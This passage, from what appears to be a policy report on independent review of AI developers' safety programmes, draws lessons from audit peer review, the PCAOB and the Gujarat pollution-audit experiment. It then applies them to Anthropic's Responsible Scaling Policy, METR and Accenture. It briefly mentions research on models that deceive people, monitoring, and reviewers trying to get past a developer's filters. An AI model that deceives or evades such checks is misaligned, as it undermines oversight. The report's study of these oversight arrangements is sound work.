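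### Government inspection after 2002

The AICPA's programme once covered the auditors of public companies too. In December 2001 the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche gave a clean peer review to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. Shortly afterwards Andersen admitted shredding documents from its work for Enron, which had collapsed in an accounting scandal. A former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, told the Senate that peer review was "too incestuous".

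In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of public companies. Peer review continued, but mainly for audits of private companies and other organisations. A PCAOB board member argued in *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group* that self-regulation had failed, noting that about one public company in ten had to correct its published results between 1997 and 2002. That figure doesn't show how much of the bad accounting better peer reviewers would have caught.

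| | Peer review of public companies' auditors, before 2004 | PCAOB inspection, from 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewers | Usually the firm under review | The PCAOB |
| Who they are | Practising accountants, usually from one other firm | Full-time inspectors with no current ties to audit firms |
| Who pays | The firm under review | Public companies, through a compulsory fee |
| How often | Every three years | Every year for firms with more than 100 public clients, every three years for others |
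| Overall grade | Yes | No |
| Weaknesses in the firm's quality controls | Public | Secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months |

Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested whether the old peer reviews gave clients useful information. They collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counted the public-company clients each firm gained and lost in the 12 months after its review. The 453 firms with clean reviews gained 3.5 per cent on average. The 507 firms with significant but not serious weaknesses lost 0.3 per cent, and the 41 with one of the two bad grades lost 6.8 per cent.

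Clients probably learned something from the reviews. Hilary and Lennox found no link between a firm's grade and the clients it gained or lost in the year before the review, which suggests that clients were not already leaving badly run firms. They also found that clients reacted to weaknesses they could not have seen, such as gaps in a firm's internal monitoring, but not to weaknesses they could have seen. However, 41 firms is a small group, and the researchers had to judge which weaknesses clients could have seen.

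The same data also support the critics. Reviewers gave only 4 per cent of firms a bad grade, and they were harsher on firms that competed with their own. Hilary and Lennox worry that reviewers went easy on firms that were no threat to them. They read every firm's written response and found none that disputed its review, which suggests that the difference did not arise because rivals were unfairly strict.

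In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) examined what changed when PCAOB inspectors took over from peer reviewers, using 1,982 peer reviews and the first 545 PCAOB inspection reports, published from 2005 to 2007. Clients showed no reliable reaction to the inspection reports. Firms with several faults did somewhat worse the following year than firms with none, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

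The format of the reports probably explains this better than the inspectors' skill. Inspectors listed the faults they found in individual audits. Larger firms generally do better audits, but they had longer lists because inspectors read more of their files. Clients had reacted most to the overall grade and to weaknesses in a firm's quality controls, and the PCAOB published neither. Congress had written the secrecy rule into the law. A report on an AI developer that listed individual faults without an overall judgement would be just as hard to use.

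Inspection removed a serious conflict of interest in peer review, where firms chose their own reviewers. Lennox and Pittman found that 18 of 26 firms with a bad grade (69 per cent) chose a different reviewer the next time, compared with 283 of the other 881 firms (32 per cent). Some of the 18 may have had innocent reasons for switching, but a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a clear reason to be lenient. An experiment in Gujarat, India, has tested what happens when companies cannot choose their own pollution auditors. Firms with bad grades were also more likely to leave the peer-review programme once inspections began.

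The PCAOB apparently used the old peer review grades to inspect the worst firms first. Of the previously peer-reviewed firms it inspected in 2004, 12 per cent had received a bad grade, compared with 3 per cent in 2005 and none in the next two years. An AI regulator could use voluntary reviews to decide which developers to inspect first.

This doesn't show whether audits improved under inspection, because Lennox and Pittman measured only what clients learned. They cite a working paper by Gunny and Zhang, which linked breaches of accounting rules in PCAOB reports to lower-quality earnings figures from the firms' clients, but found no such link for peer-review findings. Almost half of small audit firms left the market after the reform, according to LSE Business Review's *Should auditors be reviewed by peers or should the state do it?* (2016). The reform seems to have made reviewers more independent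 but public reports less useful. An AI review could avoid this trade-off if someone other than the developer chose the reviewers and the overall judgement was still published.

### How scientists review public research laboratories

Research has few written standards like the ones accountants use, so research agencies ask people who do similar work to judge it.

The National Academies, a private nonprofit that advises the US government on science, have assessed the laboratories of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) since 1959. NIST does research on measurement, on subjects from atomic clocks to building fires. The NIST director asks for each assessment and decides which laboratories it covers, but the Academies choose the panel. Panel members are volunteers from universities, companies and other laboratories, and the Academies check them for conflicts of interest.

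The charge, or formal list of questions for the panel, has typically asked:

- how the technical work compares with the best in the world;
- whether the staff have the right expertise for the laboratory's goals;
- whether they have adequate facilities, equipment and people;
- how well the laboratory gets its results to those who need them.

Panel members read background material and then spend a few days at the laboratory, where they hear presentations, tour the facilities and question the researchers. They discuss their conclusions in private and write a report, which other experts check before the Academies publish it. The report gives reasons and recommendations instead of a grade.

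The Academies have also repeatedly assessed the Army Research Laboratory, usually in two-year cycles, with a separate panel for each main field. Panels considered whether the research was as good as that of leading laboratories elsewhere, whether the researchers understood related work by others, and whether they had suitable equipment, models and qualifications. The Army asked for technical advice and kept decisions about budgets and priorities for itself.

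The laboratory largely decides what to present to these panels, and they have only a few days, which leaves little time to investigate beyond the presentations. It is also hard to check a panel's accuracy the way the Labor Department checked peer reviewers, because a second panel would have no written standard to apply.

Staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, decide which proposals to fund after taking advice from outside scientists. Every few years, a group of outsiders called a Committee of Visitors examines how one part of the agency made those decisions. Members read a sample of files on funded and rejected proposals, each containing the proposal, the scientists' reviews and the staff's reasons for the decision. Members do not read files in which they have a conflict of interest.

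The committee asks whether the staff chose suitable reviewers, whether the file explains the decision, and whether the funded projects make sense as a group. The NSF publishes the committee's report with its own response.

The refusals matter because reviewers cannot judge how well an agency chooses from the funded projects alone. Every funded project could be excellent even if staff routinely turned down unfamiliar ideas. Similarly, reviewers cannot tell from an AI developer's published safety research which tests managers decided not to run, which safeguards they dropped, or which staff warnings they closed without action. A reviewer could ask for a sample of those decisions too, as long as the company kept records of them.

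The Department of Energy's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy published a peer review guide in 2004 that separates the review of a project from the review of a programme. Project reviewers ask whether one team is doing good work and making progress, while programme reviewers ask whether all the projects together serve the programme's goals, whether there are gaps, and whether managers run the programme well.

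A programme can be poor even if every project in it is good. Suppose an AI developer has ten excellent teams studying whether its models deceive people and nobody studying how an intruder might steal the models. All ten project reviews would be favourable, and only someone who compared the whole list of projects with the risks would notice the gap.

### Using both approaches for an AI developer

The accountants' method suits the parts of a safety programme that have clear rules. A reviewer could pick 20 decisions to release or deploy a model and check each for the test results, safeguards and approval that the company's safety framework requires. If an approval were missing, the reviewer would ask why, as a peer reviewer does with a faulty audit. The cause might be one manager's mistake or software that lets anyone release a model without approval.

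A reviewer using only this method would have passed Tarn, the invented company that scored refusals as wrong answers. A panel of scientists would probably have caught the mistake, but only if someone had shown them the transcripts. Tarn's managers could have filled a three-day visit with their best research and never mentioned the biology test.

Reviewers can reduce both weaknesses by having accountants and scientists review the same decisions. The accountants select the decisions, including cases in which the company chose not to act, and check the records against the framework. The scientists then examine the underlying science. They also need the full list of the company's safety projects, because a risk that nobody there is studying would not appear in even a perfect sample of the company's work.

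## Commissioning the review and choosing the reviewers

Accountants and scientists can examine a developer's decisions together only if someone commissions the review and the company gives them access. The commissioning party sets the review's terms, receives the report and usually chooses the reviewers. Arthur Andersen's clean peer review shows how badly a review can fail when the firm under review chooses the reviewers.

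### Who orders the review

| Commissioning party | Candour | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Staff may talk freely about technical problems, less so about their bosses | Quick and broad, but managers can narrow it | Weak, because managers choose who judges them |
| Board or trust | Staff can criticise executives more safely | Good if executives carry out the order | Better, especially if its members own no shares |
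| Regulator | Staff are guarded, because their answers could lead to penalties | The law can compel it | Strong, unless politicians interfere |
| Insurer | The company has a reason to hide anything that raises its premium | A condition of the insurance | The insurer wants an accurate picture, but mainly of losses it would pay for |
| Industry body | Good among practitioners if the report stays private | Members agree to it, but rivals worry about trade secrets | Members share an interest in avoiding scandal |

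Managers currently order most reviews of AI developers. They can give an outsider a laptop within days, and staff tend to cooperate with a project their boss supports. But managers also made the decisions under review, and they can pick a reviewer they expect to be gentle or leave an awkward subject out of the terms. Experts quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* worry about the reviewers' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose them. If managers order the review through the company's lawyers, they may also be able to keep the report out of court as a privileged document.

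A board can order a review of the company's managers. The panel that reviewed BP's refineries had to judge the company's leaders, and accounts still differ on whether the board or the chief executive appointed it. An AI developer can prevent such confusion by publishing who appointed its reviewers. Directors, like managers, often own shares, so a trust or committee whose members own none is better placed to commission a review that may find problems.

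A regulator can choose the reviewer and make the company pay. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require a bank to pay for a report by an outside expert, and can either approve the bank's choice of expert or appoint one itself. This would suit AI well, because a government could order a thorough review without first hiring a large staff of machine-learning researchers.

The AI industry does not yet have an equivalent of INPO or the nuclear plants' insurer. Until a regulator has the power to order reviews, a board committee or an independent trust is probably the best party to commission them. It should receive the report at the same time as management, so that executives cannot soften it first.

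### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8, 2026, and commits the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic says it will "work toward" regular public reviews of these reports by outside reviewers, and calls the practice an experiment. It must complete a review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted".

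A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. That can happen in two ways:

- The company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

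Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year multiplied a developer's effective scale (a combined measure of computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms) by 9, a doubled year would multiply it by 81. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because more research effort does not bring proportionate progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the policy, calls the requirement "a very high bar".

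A report is significantly redacted if its public version omits so much that readers could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, the official responsible for the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can decide whether a report meets that definition. Anthropic also shows the full report to at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version is misleading.

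The trigger came close to operating in November 2026, and the result was confusing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 Anthropic declared in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not think this model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

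Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a company and the other about a model. The duty to commission a review depends on a model, so Anthropic could accept that it has met the threshold and still argue that no review is mandatory.

The measurements also leave Anthropic a great deal of discretion over whether it has triggered its own review. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's 11-week investigation of how AI was speeding up the company's research. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of AI capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate is close to double, and the interval extends well below and above double.

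In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it disagreed with the company about whether those models had reached its early warning threshold, and thought it plausible that they had already crossed it. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and other internal data for this work, which was more than its minimum duty. That minimum would matter more if the company fell out with its reviewers.

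A fixed date would be a better trigger for a review. American accounting firms cannot put off a peer review by deciding that their work has not changed enough. A developer could commission a full review every year, and an extra one after a serious incident, without first settling a difficult scientific question about its own models.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can appoint members of its board. Since version 3.2 of the policy took effect on April 29, 2026, they have been able to request an outside review of all or part of a risk report, whether or not the report meets the two conditions. Anthropic must also get their approval for the external reviewers it selects.

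This is a real check on management. The trustees could have ended the confusion in November by requesting a review. But they still depend on Anthropic to carry it out, and the review can be private. The board can also change the policy without the trustees' consent, after consulting them. In July it changed the threshold for automated research to make clear that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making that progress much faster than it would otherwise be.

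Reviewers' comments may also come too late to influence the company's decisions. Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each risk report and make the final decision about the company's plans. Anthropic then shares the report with the board and the trustees. Within a week of that, it sends the report to external reviewers and asks them to comment within 30 days. Anthropic says it is trying to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the trustees consider the report.

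The policy also provides for a third party to review, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. This is closer to a review of the programme, because it covers how the company works as well as what it writes about its models. But the reviewer checks only procedure, and Tarn, the invented company with the badly scored biology test, would have passed that kind of check. The policy does not expressly require the trustees to approve the reviewer.

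### Other pledges and laws

Most of the other commitments give developers even more choice over whom to hire and what to show them.

| Rule or pledge | What brings outsiders in | Who chooses them | What they examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, risk report review | The two conditions, or a request from the trustees | Anthropic, with the trustees' approval | The risks of the models in the report and the safeguards around them |
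| Anthropic's policy, procedural review | About once a year | Anthropic | The programme, but only its procedures |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges, September 2026 | The company's promise | The company | The programme, in principle |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company's promise | The company | Safety practices |
| EU Code of Practice | A new model with systemic risk, with exceptions | The developer | Mainly the model |

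In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, restates the company's September pledge as a voluntary, unilateral commitment to give evaluators access like an employee's. Such access could support a review of the whole safety programme. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can assess how the company operates and verify that it keeps its safety commitments. However, no outside body can require Anthropic to let them examine every part of the programme.

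UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories of the White House accord. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they promised to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators". The "or" allows very different amounts of scrutiny. One signatory could have an auditor follow its release decisions for a year, another could hire a firm that mostly tests models, and both could claim to have kept the promise. The signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, but this will reduce these differences only if they also agree on what the auditor will examine.

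The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators assess their most capable models. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search for a qualified evaluator without finding one. The second exception shows that the drafters expected a shortage of reviewers. Signatories must also keep a safety framework, but the duty to bring in external evaluators applies to the model rather than the framework.

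California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company that uses few outsiders can comply by saying so. Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers a defence in some lawsuits if a private body approved by the state had certified their model or application. A further bill, AB 1405, was meant to make AI auditors enrol with a state agency and follow rules of conduct. Such a register would help a board check who it is hiring, but neither bill, as introduced, required a developer to commission a review of its safety programme.

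Amodei proposed a stronger law in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it would require tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and would let regulators block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risks were unacceptable. Independent evaluators would also examine a company's internal operations to judge whether its safety practices were adequate. The law would therefore cover both the model and the safety programme, and licensing would give the government some control over who does the reviewing. Much would still depend on whether each company could choose its own reviewer from the licensed firms.

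### The Gujarat experiment

Researchers have tested what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their auditors. In Gujarat, a state in western India, factories with a high potential to pollute must have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year and report the results to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each factory hired its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this for about half of a group of 473 factories. They selected those factories at random and left the rest under the old system for comparison. The experiment ran for two years and made several changes together:

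- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of factories and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particles in the air, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit.

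Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that the old system's incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This was modest compared with the differences among factories, but most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

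Paying reviewers from a central fund should be the easiest practice to transfer to AI. Developers could contribute in proportion to their spending on computing power, much as utilities pay dues to INPO, and an independent board could pay the reviewers. This would prevent a developer from threatening a harsh reviewer's income, though the developer could still refuse to cooperate.

Random assignment is harder because Gujarat had many auditors who could all take the same measurements, while AI has a few organisations with different skills. A random draw could send a biosecurity group to examine how a company guards its model weights. The fund's board could instead pick by lot from a short list of qualified teams with no conflicts of interest. Even with three names on the list, no reviewer could win the job by pleasing the developer.

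Back-checks work for some of the evidence. A second team could re-run a sample of model tests or read the records of ten release decisions, then compare its findings with the first team's. It could not use this method to check whether managers listen to bad news, and two competent teams may honestly disagree about that. The second team would also need access to confidential material, which developers have been reluctant to give even to a first team.

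Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory for high emissions, so an honest report had consequences. A critical review of an AI developer may lead only to bad press. Because the researchers made their changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A fund that copied the central payment but left out the back-checks might see much less improvement than Gujarat did.

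The effect would probably be smaller for reviewers of AI developers. They have public reputations to protect, and nobody has shown that they falsify results on anything like the scale of Gujarat's old auditors. They are more likely to avoid a subject or soften a sentence, which is harder to detect than a false number. But the conflict of interest is the same, and a fund costs little compared with what developers already plan to spend.

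### Conflict rules for reviewers

Before choosing reviewers, the commissioning party should write down which ties would disqualify them. Anthropic requires the external reviewers of its risk reports to know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and to have reasons to be candid. For example, it rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and anyone above them in the organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

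The same people may not have close personal relationships with anyone at Anthropic, which the policy defines as family ties, romantic relationships and shared homes. This definition is clear enough to enforce, but it leaves out friends, former colleagues and co-authors. In a field as small as AI safety, a reviewer could have worked beside an Anthropic manager for five years and still qualify. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave no competent reviewers, so reviewers who have them should disclose them and not review the work of the people concerned.

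The policy's conflict rules also don't require a cooling-off period, which is a minimum gap between working for a company and reviewing it, or between reviewing it and working for it. US law bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit for the firm within the previous year. AI reviewers face the same temptation because developers can offer them much higher salaries than nonprofits can, and a reviewer who hopes to join a company soon is unlikely to annoy it. One year in each direction seems a reasonable minimum. A longer ban would remove more conflicts but would also discourage the best researchers from doing reviews.

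The rule on equity should be stricter, because former employees often keep shares in a developer and a critical report could lower the shares' value. Former employees should sell their shares before joining the team. Anyone who cannot sell can brief the reviewers on how the company works but should not help write the findings.

The company will also want to vet the reviewers, and it has good reason to run background checks on people who may learn how it protects its models from spies. But a company with an unlimited right to reject individuals can reject the reviewer most likely to find a problem. It should have to submit any objection to the commissioning party in writing, on grounds of security or a conflict of interest, and the commissioning party should decide. The final report can then state how many people the company objected to and how many of them the commissioning party removed.

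In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. A shared minimum helps because a small nonprofit negotiating alone can easily give way to a developer that could choose another evaluator. AEF-1 covers only evaluations, so anyone who uses it to commission a review of a whole safety programme also has to agree on access to staff, the board and records of decisions.

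### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's appointment of Accenture in September 2026 illustrates these rules. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work and will test Anthropic's models, try to make them misbehave, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

Accenture was already a large customer of Anthropic. Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also helps other businesses and governments adopt AI. A finding that delayed a model or damaged the model's reputation could therefore inconvenience Accenture's staff and clients.

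On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on what would make embedded evaluators "meaningfully independent". The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* sets out their three minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them.
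- The evaluator should not accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture meets the first condition. It appears to fail the second, because its Claude Code deployment is Anthropic's largest and would be hard to call insignificant. The two companies have announced nothing that would breach the third. The signatories did not object to direct payment as such, but in practice it can differ little from conditional payment, because a developer can pay the full fee for a critical report and then decline to renew the contract.

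Accenture does better under Anthropic's own rules for external reviewers. It is a huge firm with clients in many industries, so its survival does not depend on AI developers. The rules also forbid a "financial interest" in Anthropic but do not specify whether a large business relationship counts. A commissioning party can avoid this argument by naming customers, suppliers and resellers in its conflict rules.

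Anthropic defends the direct payment on the grounds that the work is important and urgent. It says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term, but no such fund exists yet. It also values Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI. These are fair reasons to start before the ideal arrangement is ready, but they explain the payment better than the choice of firm, because Anthropic could have paid an evaluator that was not also a major customer.

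Some safeguards could be adopted before a fund exists. Anthropic could commit in advance to several years' fees, give up the right to cancel over findings, and let the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether to renew. Accenture could separate the evaluators from the staff who sell AI services and not pay the evaluators for bringing in other business. Neither company has announced terms as specific as these.

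ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* explains that the arrangement is not exclusive. Anthropic will use other evaluators, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers. Having several clients makes Accenture less dependent on any one of them, but it also gives the firm a reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult, since other potential clients will be watching how it treats Anthropic.

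Independent funding does not remove all doubts about a reviewer's independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it planned to pay for its own work at Anthropic. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have still questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Donors, like customers, can have opinions and personal connections. METR's arrangement is still better, because Anthropic cannot cut its income after a bad report. Using both organisations is better than relying on either, provided they don't just split the subjects between them without checking each other's work.

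### A team for a sample review

Suppose Tarn's board wants a 12-week review of the company's whole safety programme. A team of ten could cover the main skills:

| Reviewers | Background | Main work at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 lead | Has run reviews of whole organisations | Agrees the terms, settles disputes within the team and answers for the report |
| 3 machine-learning researchers | Have trained large models, built tests for them or studied deceptive behaviour | Re-run tests, read transcripts and judge the research |
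| 2 security specialists | Have attacked and defended large computer systems | Check whether an intruder or employee could steal or alter a model |
| 1 biologist | Has designed laboratory work and tests of biological knowledge | Judges what the biology results mean |
| 2 auditors | Know how to sample records and trace a fault to its cause | Select release decisions and check each against the framework |
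| 1 specialist in organisational safety | Has investigated accidents in a field such as nuclear power or aviation | Interviews staff and studies how warnings reach managers |

The biologist and a machine-learning researcher would need to read Tarn's transcripts together. The biologist might see that the questions came from textbooks but assume that the scoring was sound, while the researcher might notice that the script counted refusals as wrong answers. The auditors would then check whether the script had scored other tests. The specialist in organisational safety would ask whether anyone at Tarn had noticed the mistake and, if so, what happened when they mentioned it.

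At least one of the machine-learning researchers should have worked at a frontier developer. A former insider knows that the important argument about a release may be in a chat channel instead of the committee's minutes, and can tell when a manager's explanation is implausible. Someone from another developer is usually a better choice than a former Tarn employee, who may have friends to protect or a grudge to settle. If only a former Tarn employee has the necessary knowledge, the lead should keep that person away from their old team's work.

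Tarn's board might also want a well-known public figure, as BP had in James Baker. Such a person can help the public trust the report and can get executives to return calls, but adds little to the examination itself. The board should therefore add that person to the ten rather than replace a specialist.

Even a team of ten would have to choose what to examine closely. A biologist would be less skilled at examining chemical weapons research, and two security specialists cannot test every system in a large company. The team lead should have a budget to bring in experts for a few days when the team finds something it does not understand. INPO did much the same when it set up separate visits for corrosion and steam generators.

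### The supply of reviewers

Few organisations can yet do this work, and most of those available are small. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams had. It was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and had begun talks with several others, including Hugging Face. SecureBio had only to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, a much narrower task than METR's.

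These appointments and OpenAI's in November have made the market larger than it was a year earlier, but they also occupy some of the same people. Each organisation that spends the winter working inside one developer has fewer experienced staff available for the next.

Anthropic has compared METR's role with that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs used the same comparison to criticize the arrangement. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, adding that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience behind them. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but his point about the amount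 of material is sound, since even INPO needs hundreds of people to review plants that change slowly.

The reviews would need a modest number of people. If a team of ten spent 12 weeks on each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, the reviews would take 720 person-weeks a year, equivalent to about 16 people working full-time for 45 weeks. One team could not finish all six in a year, so the industry would need at least two teams, or 20 people. Follow-up visits, reports and training would add to this workload.

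But 12 weeks is short for reviewing a whole programme. METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic covered only the effect of AI on the speed of the company's own research. A ten-person team with about the same time for every subject combined would have to rely on samples and on existing work by others. Covering each subject as thoroughly as METR did would take several times as many people.

The main obstacle is probably finding qualified reviewers, not money. If Anthropic and Accenture spread their planned investments evenly over time, they will together spend at least $400 million a year, more than three times INPO's annual budget. But they cannot quickly hire people who have trained the largest models, know how to investigate an organisation and have no stake in the result. Most people who have trained such models work for the developers.

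AI developers could lend staff to a pooled review body, as utilities do to INPO, as long as those staff did not review their own employer or a direct competitor's most sensitive methods. Accountants, security specialists and accident investigators from other industries could join sooner, since they need less knowledge of how to train a model.

Until there are enough reviewers, commissioning parties have to choose between reviewing one part of a company closely and reviewing all of it quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators in September but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. A shortage of reviewers makes such control more likely. It also weakens the commissioning party's position, because a board that knows of only one qualified team can hardly threaten to replace it for doing a poor job.

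## Setting the scope and the criteria

Because reviewers are scarce, they and the commissioning party need to agree in writing on what to examine and what to leave out. This document, the scope, lists the questions, the evidence, the exclusions and the criteria, which are the standards the reviewers will use to judge their findings. The scope limits what readers can learn from even an excellent report. BP's panel examined five refineries, so nobody could learn from its report about dangers at the company's offshore wells.

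### The choices in order

The commissioning party first decides how closely to review each part of the programme. If Tarn's ten reviewers divided their 12 weeks equally among all eight parts, each part would get 15 person-weeks, with no time left to write the report. They would do better to look briefly at all eight and closely at two or three. The brief look can reveal a risk that nobody at the company is working on, and the close look can produce findings detailed enough to act on. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on some subjects, provided that a company's audits together cover everything. That works only if someone keeps a list of what earlier reviews left out.

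Reviewers next choose which risks to include. Brundage and colleagues propose four categories: deliberate misuse of models, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Safety frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks, so reviewers who take their list from the company's framework will probably miss the social effects. That omission may be reasonable in a short review, as long as the reviewers disclose it in their report.

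The scope also needs a start date and an end date. Homewood and colleagues warn of "review-time behavior", in which staff temporarily change their habits because they expect reviewers. The period should therefore end before the company learned of the review and be long enough to include several release decisions. The findings will go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to list the conditions on which each conclusion depends, such as the model version and its safety settings, and to withdraw the conclusion when one of them changes. They would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and releases and incidents as they happen. They recommend continuous automated monitoring for anything that changes daily, such as the behaviour of a public product.

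The review should cover internal models as well as released ones, because internal models may have wider permissions. The company should give the reviewers a complete list of its models, including research versions and cheaper variants. The reviewers can compare this list with records of how the company used its computing hardware, and ask about any large job that matches no model on the list.

The right criteria depend on the review's question. A company's own framework is the obvious standard for compliance, because its promises are specific to the company's work. But the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic's board did in July 2026 when it changed the threshold for automated research. Reviewers should therefore judge each decision against the version in force when it was made. Laws hold every developer to the same standard, though few yet detail how to do safety work well. Outside standards,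 such as ISO 27001 for information security, make companies easier to compare, but most parts of a safety programme have no such standard.

Expert judgement has to cover what the other criteria leave out, but it is the easiest criterion for a company to dispute. The experts should therefore write down what a sound test requires before they see the company's results. They can share these requirements with the company but withhold some details, as INPO did with its instructions to evaluators. For example, Tarn should know that reviewers will try to get past its filters, but not which prompts they will use.

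Finally, the commissioning party decides how much confidence the report should give. This affects all the earlier choices, because greater confidence requires more time and deeper access for each question.

### Three levels of compliance review

Homewood and colleagues break the design of a compliance review into six questions. For each one they suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach.

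| Design question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What information do they use? | Documents on how the company intends to govern itself | Those documents, records of its procedures, and staff interviews | All of these, plus observation of daily work and technical evidence |
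| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of specific controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result; key stakeholders also get a summary | A summary; key stakeholders also get detailed results |
| What happens after a failure? | The company delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in a broader set of key areas |
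| When do reviews happen? | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Homewood and colleagues include the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) at every level because they have long experience of checking compliance and handling sensitive information, although they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR know the technology well but had never done a compliance review when Homewood and colleagues wrote in 2025. The other candidates are consulting firms, specialist AI auditors, security auditors and law firms. Lawyers are skilled interviewers, but the legal privilege they can offer would be unsuitable if the public wants to read the report.

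How reviewers assess compliance has the greatest effect on what they find. If they use the company's framework as written, the results take little work to produce and are easy to understand, but vague promises are almost impossible to break. A control framework turns each promise into specific checks with yes-or-no answers. For example, if the company has promised to keep a safety case accurate after it releases a model, reviewers could check whether two named people monitor the safety case, whether the team reviews the threats every quarter, and whether it meets after each release to reassess the case.

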